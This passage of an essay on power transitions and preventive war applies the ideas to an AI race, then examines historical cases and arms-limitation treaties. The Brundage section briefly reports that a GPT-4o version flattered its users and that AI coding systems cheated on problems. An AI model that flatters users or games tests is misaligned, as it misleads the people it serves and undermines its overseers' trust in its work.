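A shorter timetable weakens the case for hurrying. Racing might shorten the period of uncertainty by decades if AGI were 30 years away, but by much less if it is only a few years away. Racing also leaves governments less time to set up the shared tests and reporting that Kreps wants. The uncertainty may also have no clear end. Kreps herself notes that people mean different things by AGI, so two governments could disagree about whether either had built it.

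Kreps's assumption about transparency has held up better, but only partly. Developers still publish test results and safety reports for many of the models they release, and outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing power a company or country has. But outsiders can't easily tell what that computing power is used for or how capable an unreleased system is, which is what a rival government would most want to know. Kreps recognises that states have an incentive to hide this, since a state that discloses its progress while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests that China might see secrecy as a way to gain an early edge.

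Brundage thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners. In 2025, he read the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as allowing each company to relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that AI coding systems were cheating on problems. He also cites RAND research that found that leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their systems against the most capable state hackers.

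Brundage expects the consequences to become more serious as governments adopt AI for national security. Automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it. A state that believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might attack first on incomplete information. He calls this pre-emptive war, though by Levy's distinction it is preventive. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries. Brundage fears that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. In the same volume, Fearon also finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising, because they make panicked responses more likely.

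Kreps can answer that a slow race isn't necessarily a careful one. It might produce many secret, half-finished systems that fail unpredictably. A longer period of uncertainty also leaves more time for a crisis. Suppose each year carries a 2% risk of a serious one. The total risk is then about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty, so the five-year period would be safer unless racing raised the yearly risk to nearly 8%. Kreps and Brundage disagree, in effect, about whether it would, and nobody has measured the yearly risk with or without racing.

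However, she compares fast, open development with slow, secretive development, so openness could account for all the benefit. Slow, open development would leave less to misjudge in any given year and give governments more time to prepare. Her case for speed depends on openness being easier to achieve in a race, but racing gives each side more reason to hide what it has. The volume's editors also ask whether competition would make transparency less likely, even after AGI arrives.

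Both essays are mainly about the pace of AI progress, and the accidents Brundage fears could happen even if relative power barely moved. If only one country slowed down, power could shift faster than it did during the race.

### When slowness still helps

Whether a slower shift is safer depends a good deal on what causes it. A government can't deter another country's economic growth by monitoring it, so when growth causes the shift, the shift's size and pace and the governments' patience matter most. Slower growth gives the rising state more time to compensate its rival. It also delays the largest losses, and governments give less weight to losses that are further away. A slower pace helps least when the total shift is large compared with the harm a war would do and both governments expect the shift to continue.

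Slowness helps with a weapons programme if a rival can see the work in time and credibly threaten to stop it, or if inspections make building so expensive that a modest payment is enough to persuade a state not to build. Neither condition holds when nobody can see the programme. The rival may then doubt that it is slow or purely civilian. Such doubt can lead to war, as when the United States attacked Iraq over a weapons programme that did not exist.

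Slower progress in AI helps only if it also slows the power shift or gives governments time that they use, for example to agree on safety standards and ways to check them. Brundage notes that earlier arms control agreements with serious checks took years to research and negotiate. That is a good reason to want more time, but a much weaker one if governments spend those years working in secret.

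## What happened in past power transitions

States have overtaken one another many times over the past two centuries. Most researchers who studied these shifts asked whether war becomes more likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one. Few measured how quickly it caught up, so most of their work can't show whether fast shifts led to war more often than slow ones.

### Overtaking and war

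A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He thought an even balance of power was the most dangerous arrangement, while many scholars at the time believed it kept the peace. In his account, the strongest state shapes the international order to suit itself. A rising state that dislikes this order tolerates it while weak and challenges it once the two states are about equal. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the declining state attacks early, before its odds of winning get worse.

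Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared the leading states over periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975, measuring power by national output. They found no wars between leading states when one was clearly stronger, or when the two were equal and neither was overtaking the other. Five of the ten cases in which one overtook the other ended in war. Organski expected a challenger that rose quickly to be more dangerous, because leaders on both sides would have little time to adjust. But he and Kugler recorded only whether one state overtook another, which could have happened at almost any speed.

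Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) made a similar idea famous as the Thucydides Trap, named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Allison counted 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Germany's rise relative to Britain and France since the 1990s.

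Critics object to the choice of cases. Japan's economy was less than a quarter the size of the American one in 1941, so Japan was not close to displacing the United States. The Soviet economy never overtook the American one either, and Germany in the 1990s was an ally of both Britain and France. Joseph Nye, a political scientist, noted that Britain did not fight to stop Prussia from uniting Germany in 1871 but went to war with Germany in 1914. He asked whether that should count as one case or two, and counting it as two would add a peaceful case.

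Even if Allison's 16 cases were a random sample, 12 wars would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere between about 48% and 93%. He also gives no common measure of how fast power shifted, so we can't tell from his count whether power shifted more slowly in the peaceful cases.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow doubted that the moment when a rising state overtakes its rival matters. They argued that a predictable gain should have the same effect on the rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength. Both governments can see the gain coming, so the declining state should grant new demands as power shifts, and grievances should never build up enough to cause a major war. In their model, the rising state is more willing to fight if it is dissatisfied, likes taking risks and expects the war to do it little damage.

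One study explained the great wars as small wars that spread. It argued that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, but other powers may join in, as they did after Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914 and Germany attacked Poland in 1939. Its statistical analysis also showed that any measure of a state's strength has to include support from its allies. A declining state can look for new allies, so the balance may tip later than a comparison of the two states alone would suggest.

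Fearon's model, published three years later, limits this argument to shifts slow enough for concessions to offset them.

### Tests that measure the change in power

Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, directly tested whether the pace of a power shift affects the risk of war. His thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covers nearly every pair of states in every year from 1821 to 2001, more than 570,000 observations. He measured power with the Composite Index of National Capabilities, which averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy, soldiers and military spending. He measured pace as the average yearly change in the power gap between two states over the previous five years.

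States were more likely to start fighting when the gap in power between them changed faster. After controlling for the size of the gap, distance, alliances and type of government, Fogg found that the pairs with the fastest-changing gaps were about six percentage points more likely to start fighting in a given year than the pairs with the slowest. Very few gaps changed nearly that fast. An increase in speed of one standard deviation added about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, which is more than the average risk of 0.11%.

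There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Fogg counted any use of force as a war, so a brief border clash counts as much as the First World War. His measure also treats a widening gap in power the same as a narrowing one. He did separate the two in another version, which divided the gap by the two states' average power and so came closer to how the bargaining models define relative power. In that version, fighting was slightly more common where the gap was narrowing, but the estimate was weak and doesn't compare fast shifts with slow ones. Fogg also acknowledges that a state may arm quickly because it already expects an attack, in which case the expectation of war causes the shift in power.

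Fogg cites the opposite conclusion from Alsharabati (1997), who found slower transitions more dangerous because the two states stay near equality for longer. Both could be right, since Fogg estimated the risk per year and Alsharabati considered how long the transition lasted. In Fogg's data, close or powerful rivals of similar strength began fighting in 3.2% of years. At that rate, the risk would be about 15% over a five-year transition and 48% over a twenty-year one. The five-year transition would be as dangerous overall only if its yearly risk were almost four times as high.

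Fogg measured changes in power that had already happened rather than those leaders expected. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, uses the actual change in the following year as a stand-in for what leaders expected. It covers pairs of neighbouring states and pairs that include a major power from 1816 to 2010. A larger coming shift made a militarised dispute more likely, but the effect, though statistically significant, was negligible in practice.

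The median shift in those data was small, at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size would take a state from twice its rival's capabilities to 1.9 times in a year. In the base case of Fearon's model, the first shift large enough to rule out a bargain raised a state's chance of winning a war from 30% to about 36%. That shift would score about 0.22, more than four times the median, if each state's chance of winning matched its share of the pair's combined capabilities. A smaller shift would rule out a bargain between much more patient governments, but a good part of the yearly movement in the index is temporary and gives them little reason to fight.

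Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested the theory more directly. They used a statistical model of each state's future power to estimate what leaders could have expected. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, its rival became more likely to start one. This is good evidence for the preventive motive because it separates expected strength from present strength. However, it doesn't show whether a fast rise in power is more dangerous than a slow one.

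In the model of a newer study, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), extreme shifts in power that are less likely to happen are more dangerous than moderate ones that are more likely. This claim rests on the model alone. The study's statistical test, on major powers from 1816 to 1992, supports a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

### How great powers respond to decline

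Instead of starting a preventive war, a declining power can retrench, meaning it cuts its commitments abroad and lets its allies do more. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. They found that the rate of decline explained how far the state retrenched and in what form.

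In a study of 18 declining states, those that fell faster were more likely to drop risky commitments, rely on others and cut military spending. They were also less likely to start or escalate a dispute, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the preventive war argument would predict. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary of the findings from International Security, reports that 11 to 15 of the states retrenched. War broke out around the time a rival overtook the declining state in one to four cases, depending on how one counts.

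Over five years, the declining states cut their military personnel by an average of 0.8%, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1%. States in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements, about twice as many as the average great power. Declining states were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute.

Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their old rank, so these cases may have been less threatening than a permanent shift. MacDonald and Parent also ranked states by economic output, which can change without much effect on the odds of winning a war. Their evidence is strongest against the idea that fast economic decline usually leads to violence, and much weaker on sudden military shifts.

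### Too few fast shifts

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". If they are right, the samples above contain almost none of the shifts that matter most to Fearon's argument. In his model, only shifts above a threshold cause war, so a study of mostly small shifts would find a small average effect whether he is right or pace hardly matters.

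Some dangerous shifts may be missing from the historical record because the threat of attack deterred a state from building weapons. Nuclear weapons provide the clearest examples of sudden shifts in power, such as the end of the American atomic monopoly in 1949, but only about ten states have ever built them.

Monteiro and Debs also found that the standard model, Fearon's, gives a rising state every reason to wait, yet Germany and Japan both started wars against stronger powers while they were still rising. They argue that a leading state can restrict a weaker state's trade and access to resources, so the weaker state invests less than it could because it expects to lose part of the return. If the lost growth is worth more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no bargain can prevent fighting.

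In this account, the imbalance between the two states causes the war, and a slower power shift would not remove that imbalance. The danger is greatest when the weaker state has few resources of its own and no international rules restrain the stronger one. Trying to prevent war by holding back a rival's economy could therefore provoke one.

### Germany and Russia, 1912–1914

Two cases from the years around 1900 show what the statistics leave out. In the first, a Russian military programme seemed to set a date for Germany's decline. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905, and its army took years to recover. In late 1913 the tsar approved the outline of what was later called the Great Programme, which would by 1917 add nearly half a million men to a peacetime army of about 1.35 million. France lent Russia money for railways that would carry Russian troops west faster. Russian planners hoped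 that by 1917 their army would be ready to fight about 18 days after mobilisation, only a few days later than Germany's.

The German war plan relied on those days. Germany intended to defeat France in about six weeks, while much of the Russian army was still assembling, and then turn east. Faster Russian mobilisation could ruin the plan even if the balance of power otherwise barely changed.

German leaders had discussed going to war early even before Russia adopted the programme. On 8 December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came, the better. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait another eighteen months for the navy, and the meeting ended without a decision to go to war. In the spring of 1914, Moltke told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years. He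 said Germany could still win now and urged Jagow to steer policy towards an early war.

On 7 July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his adviser Kurt Riezler that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. Eleven days later, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that Russia would be ready to strike in a few years and would then crush Germany by sheer numbers.

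Levy proposed in 1987 that the motive for preventive war depends on how fast leaders expect their military position to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and whether they think they can win now with acceptable losses. All four concerns appear in these German statements.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. Jagow wrote down his conversation with Moltke after the war and said he had rejected the advice. Riezler's diary entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets, and historians have argued about whether he rewrote them later. After Germany's defeat, its former leaders had good reason to present the war as a response to a Russian threat. Jagow also wrote in his July letter that he did not want a preventive war, although he would not avoid a fight if one came.

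Scholars disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia explains the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in *War of Illusions* (1969) that German leaders wanted to make their country a world power and had been preparing for war since a meeting in December 1912. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), gave the fear of Russia's rise much more weight and argued that it led Germany to bring on the war deliberately. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark argued that leaders in Russia, France and Serbia shared responsibility because of the risks they took.

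A simple preventive-war account also doesn't fully explain the timing. Germany had a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia was fighting Japan and facing a revolution at home, but it did not attack. The reply is that German leaders didn't yet expect Russia to recover so quickly. Jack Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) adds another difficulty, which is that leaders of several continental powers saw 1914 as a favourable year for war. If power was shifting towards Russia, its leaders should have wanted to wait, yet Russia mobilised first against Austria-Hungary and then against Germany.

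The Great Programme probably strengthened an argument German generals were already making and gave it a deadline. This helps explain why German leaders accepted the risk of a European war in July 1914, but not why there was a crisis over Serbia or why the other powers refused to back down.

Russia's parliament voted on the programme's funds, and Germany could follow its progress. Debs and Monteiro's theory implies that a visible programme should be easy to deter, but the threat of a German attack didn't stop this one. Russia was allied with France and already had a large army, so it had reason to think that Germany would hesitate to attack.

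### Britain and the United States, 1895–1903

Britain faced a much larger economic shift and yielded to the United States. In 1895, the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused, and President Grover Cleveland then told Congress that an American commission should determine the border and that the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. The British cabinet overruled Salisbury in January 1896 and accepted arbitration. In 1899, the tribunal awarded Britain about 90% of the disputed territory, so Britain's main concession was to accept America's right to intervene.

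The next dispute was over a canal through Central America. An 1850 treaty barred Britain and the United States from controlling or fortifying such a canal alone. In 1900, Britain agreed to let the United States build and run one but not fortify it, and the US Senate demanded more. A new treaty in 1901 gave the Americans control and left out the ban on fortifications. The concession would itself add to American power, because warships could use the canal to move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

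The third concession concerned the border between Alaska and Canada. Both sides agreed in 1903 to send the dispute to a panel of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge. President Theodore Roosevelt let it be known that he would use troops to enforce the American claim if the panel did not support it. The British judge sided with the Americans on most points, and the Canadian members refused to sign the decision.

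British leaders understood that the United States was overtaking Britain. In 1902 Salisbury wrote privately that America was bound to forge ahead. He thought Britain could have prevented this forty years earlier by intervening in the American Civil War and reducing American power to a manageable size, but that no country gets such a chance twice.

### How fast each shift was

The table shows the rising state's share of the two countries' combined total. The output figures come from Angus Maddison's historical estimates, and the military figures from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The row for 1914–1917 assumes that Russia added 470,000 men as planned and that Germany added none.

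| Measure | Rising state | Share at start | Share at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1900–1913 | Russia | 48.7% | 49.5% | 0.06 |
| Output, 1890–1900 | United States | 58.8% | 62.8% | 0.4 |
| Military personnel, 1910–1914 | Russia | 64.9% | 60.3% | −1.2 |
| Military personnel, 1914–1917 (planned) | Russia | 60.3% | 67.2% | 2.3 |
| Warship tonnage, 1890–1900 | United States | 26.1% | 23.8% | −0.2 |
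| Warship tonnage, 1900–1910 | United States | 23.8% | 27.5% | 0.4 |

The peaceful shift in power from Britain to the United States was more than six times as fast, measured by output, as the shift from Germany to Russia that preceded the First World War. But Russia was rising much faster than the United States in planned military strength, which is closer to what worried German generals. No single measure fits both cases, because Britain was mainly concerned about its navy, while Germany was concerned about how many soldiers would be on its border and how soon they would arrive.

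The figures for 1910–1914 show why expectations matter. Germany expanded its army sharply in 1913, so it was gaining on Russia in manpower when its leaders decided that their position would worsen over time. A study that looked only at the previous five years would have recorded a shift in Germany's favour.

Even the planned increase of 2.3 points a year is well below the 5.6 points that the rising state could offset with concessions in the base case of Fearon's model, so manpower alone would not have ruled out a bargain there. The threat to the German war plan may have made the expected change in the odds much larger, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

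### What else differed

Because of geography, Britain had less to fear from American growth than Germany had from Russia's, and less to gain from fighting. Germany and Russia shared a long land border, so either army could threaten the other's territory directly. American growth threatened British influence in the Western Hemisphere but not Britain itself. A war would have exposed Canada to an American invasion that British planners had long doubted they could repel. Britain no longer had the good odds in North America that a preventive war requires.

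Britain's other enemies also made concessions to the United States more attractive. During the Venezuelan crisis, the Kaiser congratulated the president of the Transvaal on defeating a British-backed raid, and British attention turned to Germany. From 1899 to 1902, Britain was fighting a costly war in South Africa while France and Russia remained its rivals elsewhere. Settling with the United States freed British ships and money for more dangerous problems.

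Germany had several enemies too, but they were allied with each other. It could not easily settle with Russia without abandoning Austria-Hungary, its only reliable ally among the great powers. Britain had no ally with a stake in its disputes with the United States. Canada had a stake in them but did not control its own foreign policy. This fits Kim and Morrow's point that small disputes become great wars when linked interests draw in other powers.

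The theory in *An Economic Theory of War* would also have predicted less danger from the United States. It had a huge home market and most of the resources it needed, so Britain couldn't do much to limit its growth. War would have gained the Americans little that they couldn't get by waiting.

Scholars disagree most about the role of political affinity. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy has started one. The contrast between imperial Germany and Britain fits that claim, but the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 made it harder to defend. In 1994, John Owen and Christopher Layne published opposing explanations of the Venezuelan crisis. Owen argued that liberals in Britain and the United States saw each other's countries as fellow democracies and pressed for peace. Layne argued that Britain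 backed down because it was too overstretched to take on another enemy.

Layne's explanation fits the timing of the concessions better, because the two countries already shared a language and many institutions during earlier war scares. But affinity may have affected what British leaders expected from a stronger United States. Arthur Balfour, who succeeded Salisbury as prime minister in 1902, had said during the Venezuelan crisis that a war with the Americans would have some of the horror of a civil war. If British leaders trusted the United States to leave their vital interests alone, they had less reason to worry that each concession would lead to a worse demand. Jagow, by contrast, expected Russia to crush Germany as soon as it could.

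## Agreements that limit power itself

American power kept growing after Britain gave way to the United States over borders and a canal. In Fearon's model of preventive war, states also can't bargain over the shift in power itself. But a rising state can offer to limit its own rise. If it keeps its army or navy smaller than it could have been, its rival has less reason to fear waiting.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

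Fearon raised this possibility in 1995 without proving that it would work. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, supplied a proof. His model has two periods, and both governments know all the facts. In the first version they bargain only over a territory, worth 1 in each period, by much the same rules as in Fearon's model. War is certain if

$$p_2 > \frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\,p_1 + \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,c,$$

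where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising state's chances of winning in the first and second periods, $\delta$ is the declining state's discount factor and $c$ is its cost of war. If $\delta$ is 0.9, $c$ is 0.2 and the rising state starts at 0.3, the limit is about 0.66. A jump to 0.7 therefore leads to war.

In the second version, every offer also divides the resources that will determine each state's chance of winning a war in the next period. War then never happens, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. In the example, the rising state can hand over the whole territory for the first period and give up enough resources to hold its later chance of winning at 0.65. The declining state gets 1.135 from this deal and 1.13 from war, so it accepts. Its rival will be too weak to demand more later, so the declining state doesn't have to trust a promise about future demands.

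The rising state also does better under the deal, getting about 0.77 compared with 0.37 from a war that damages both states equally. It could also have gotten 0.77 by freezing its power at 0.3 and keeping about a third of the territory in the first period. Under these assumptions, the limit leaves the rising state no worse off, because it would have had to compensate its rival in advance for any extra power.

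An agreement to limit power itself can slow a fast shift. In the base case of Fearon's model, the states could agree to spread the shift over eight periods. If they kept to that schedule, they would be as safe as if the rising state could not have grown any faster.

Chadefaux concluded that a large and rapid shift in power can't explain a war by itself. Something must also have prevented the two states from bargaining over power, or made such bargaining not worthwhile. He suspects that states bargain this way more often than one would think from the list of treaties, because they also hold back without signing anything. In the eighteenth century, for example, the French minister Choiseul rebuilt the navy to only two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

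### Where a limit can fail

In Chadefaux's model, the division of resources stays fixed until the next round of bargaining, but real limits vary widely in how quickly a state can undo them. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, and a general later reversed the order. Troops can march back in hours, while a navy that has scrapped its battleships needs years to replace them. If a state can rebuild before its rival can respond, the rival still has to rely on the state's promise not to.

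A government also can't hand over some sources of power, such as its officers' experience or its scientists' knowledge. Chadefaux replies that these win wars mostly in combination with material sources of power, so a state can offset them by accepting a lower limit on weapons or territory. Luxembourg's technology, for example, will never make it a match for Russia. His reply works as long as the material part is scarce and takes time to acquire. AI software is easy to copy, like other knowledge, but it needs large numbers of chips to run on, and chips are more like ships in being scarce and slow to acquire.

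A limit may be hard to set at the right level if power grows in large steps. Chadefaux gives the example of a country's first nuclear weapon. Half a weapon is useless, so the two states can't compromise on a level between none and one. The rising state may be so weak without the weapon that it now has to fear its rival's demands, but too strong with it for its rival to tolerate.

The hardest sources of power to limit are those that states also want for other reasons. Territory provides revenue as well as soldiers, and economic growth pays for both hospitals and missiles. Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. France and West Germany partly solved this problem in 1951, when they put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority. West Germany could keep growing, but France would have early warning if it started to turn steel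 into arms.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that states can avoid war by trading such sources of power gradually, but the peace can be very bad for one of them. Suppose the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9, war costs the state receiving the demands 2, and each extra percentage point of territory adds one point to the chance of winning. The state making the demands can then take only 2% of the territory each round, whereas it could take 20% at once if territory had no effect on the chance of winning. But the demands continue, so a rival that began with half the territory would lose all of it after 25 rounds without a war.

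Whether the demands stop depends on how much each concession changes the odds of winning a war. If extra territory adds little to the odds when the two states are roughly equal, the concessions lead to a stable division near the middle. If it adds a lot, the larger state ends up with all or almost all of the territory. A government considering a limit on its own forces therefore has to ask whether it could still refuse the next demand. It is more likely to accept a limit that leaves both sides able to defend themselves.

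Fearon assumed that both states care equally about the future. Chadefaux dropped this assumption and found that war could again be possible. Suppose two states are evenly matched today, but one will soon be much weaker even if it holds most of the territory. The declining state wants a large share of the territory now, both to enjoy it and to slow its decline. A patient rising state can agree, since it will recover the territory later. A rising state that cares only about the present will refuse to give up much, and the declining state may then prefer to fight. Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy might be the most dangerous pairing, because elected leaders are often thought to be less patient, but nobody can measure governments' patience well enough to test this.

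A country that disarms to reassure one rival also weakens itself against every other rival. In a simplified model with three states, Chadefaux found that the middle one may prefer to fight a declining neighbour rather than reassure it and then face the third state with less power. A rival may also reject a limit it would accept from the current government if a less restrained one could take over and scrap the agreement.

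### Why accept a limit, and why wait

In Chadefaux's model, the rising state accepts a limit because it would otherwise face an attack. It may also want to avoid the expense of an arms race, which is high even if war never comes. Powell describes how that expense can itself cause a war. A state that must pay for a large force year after year to deter its rival may decide that a single war to remove the threat would cost less. A limit on both sides' forces reduces the expense. The rising state may also want its rival to give up something in return, or doubt that its own voters will keep paying for the build-up.

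A rising state has the most reason to wait when the declining state can't credibly threaten war. The rising state then doesn't need to make concessions to prevent an attack, and each year of growth improves the terms it can expect. Signing early could lock it into a weaker position just before it would have caught up. And if it has good reason to fear for its security in the meantime, it may see its new weapons as the only protection it can rely on.

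### Washington, 1922

Britain came out of the First World War with the world's largest navy, but the United States had announced that it wanted a navy "second to none". In November 1921, the United States had 15 unfinished capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Completing them all would have raised the American share of the two countries' capital-ship tonnage from about 46% to 59% by the mid-1920s, even if Britain had finished the four ships it had just ordered. Without those four ships, the American share would have reached about 66%.

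Prime Minister David Lloyd George said he "would pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. British admirals wanted to respond by building new ships. But the war had left Britain deep in debt, and it could not count on winning a building race against a larger economy.

The United States invited the other naval powers to Washington and opened the conference with a plan for deep cuts. The resulting treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons each and, with a few exceptions, barred all five countries from starting any for ten years. They had 18 months after the treaty took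 effect to finish scrapping their surplus ships. By Chadefaux's count, the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

The rising state therefore agreed to stop at equality with Britain when it could have gone further. But it is unclear how much it gave up, because Congress might never have paid to finish the fleet. Senator William Borah had won overwhelming support in Congress for a resolution calling for naval cuts, and The National Interest argues that this forced President Warren Harding to hold the conference. Congress's reluctance made a limit attractive to American leaders, but British leaders could not be sure that this reluctance would last, so the unfinished ships still gave the United States something to trade.

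Japan's position was different, because it was bargaining over how far behind the United States it would remain. Its naval planners wanted at least 70% of American strength, and the Americans offered 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on British and American bases in much of the western Pacific. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw a limit on Japan's fleet could work in its favour if the Americans had to cut theirs too. Although the treaty limited Japan's fleet, the freeze shifted regional power towards Japan by making it hard for the British and American navies to fight nearby. For that reason, The National Interest considers Japan the dominant naval power in the region after the treaty.

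The treaty did not provide for inspections, but each country had to tell the others when it authorised, started and finished a replacement ship, and how large the ship was. Battleships were hard to hide at the shipyard and slow to build. A country could generally start building a replacement when the old ship was 17 years old and put the new one into service three years later. A government that cheated would therefore have waited years for the benefit.

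A second treaty, signed in London in 1930 and reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt in building capital ships for most of the countries that had signed the Washington treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended for everyone, along with its limits on capital ships, at the end of 1936. Japan then built the *Yamato* and its sister ship, the most powerful battleships in the world, so secretly that other navies did not know the strength of the ships' guns and armour.

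Politics inside Japan did more to end the agreement than any sudden change in the balance at sea. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi in 1930 after his government signed the London treaty. Rebellious soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, in 1936 because he opposed higher military spending. The competition had also moved to weapons that the Washington treaty restricted less. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit land-based aircraft.

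### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials knew that the monopoly was temporary but disagreed about how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, spoke of as much as twenty years, while some of its leading scientists expected three or four. The Soviet Union was the rising state in atomic weapons during this period, if not in general military strength.

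On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to an atomic bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would have the right to inspect, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

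The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then work out how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its programme and opened its territory to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and learned much about Soviet industry and possible targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its only advantage before it could tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. Even a simultaneous exchange would have been uneven, because American scientists would still have known how to make the weapon.

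In Chadefaux's terms, the source of power was lumpy, and part of it could not be handed over. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so it had little room to trade them away a few at a time. For the Soviet Union, the important step was from no bombs to one. A limit that stopped it just short of a bomb would have left it dependent on American good faith, and a limit that allowed it one bomb would have ended the American monopoly.

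The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals could not work without Soviet consent, and further talks failed. No limits ever came into force to slow the Soviet programme.

Historians doubt that a better order of steps would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he may have been unwilling to accept any limit before he had a bomb. He also had little reason to think that the United States would attack to stop him, because it had few bombs and the Soviet Union had a large army in Europe. Many Americans were unwilling to give up the bomb on any terms that Stalin might accept, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech. The negotiators had more than three years before the Soviet test,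 about as long as it took to build a battleship, but the Soviet Union used that time to finish its bomb.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

The Soviet Union waited again in the 1960s, but this time it eventually agreed to a limit. In 1964, it had about 200 land-based missiles that could reach the United States, which had roughly four times as many that could reach the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967 and urged him to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused, arguing that offensive weapons were the real danger. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the two countries had about the same number of land-based missiles. In 1972, the Soviet Union had around 1,500 and the United States had 1,054.

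The two governments signed a pair of agreements in Moscow that May. The first, part of what became known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers on land and at sea for five years. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. The governments reduced this to one site each in 1974. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice.

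Each side had a weapons programme the other wanted to stop. The Soviet Union was adding well over a hundred land-based missiles a year, while the United States was adding none. The United States had more advanced missile-defence technology, and the Senate had come within one vote of blocking the first defence sites in 1969. The freeze let the Soviet Union keep more missiles, but the United States had more bombers and more than twice as many warheads.

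The limits on defences also made the offensive balance less sensitive to differences in numbers. If neither country could stop a retaliatory strike, a few hundred extra missiles would do little to improve either country's chance of winning a war. Fearon notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons have this effect on the great powers. This is the condition under which concessions in his model lead to a stable balance. Each government could therefore accept unequal numbers without expecting to face a worse demand later.

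Satellites could count missile silos and large radars, so both governments could check the SALT I limits without admitting inspectors. The United States had started to fit several warheads to each of its missiles, which satellite images did not show and SALT I did nothing to prevent. The Soviet Union followed within a few years, and both arsenals grew rapidly while the number of launchers stayed within the agreed limits.

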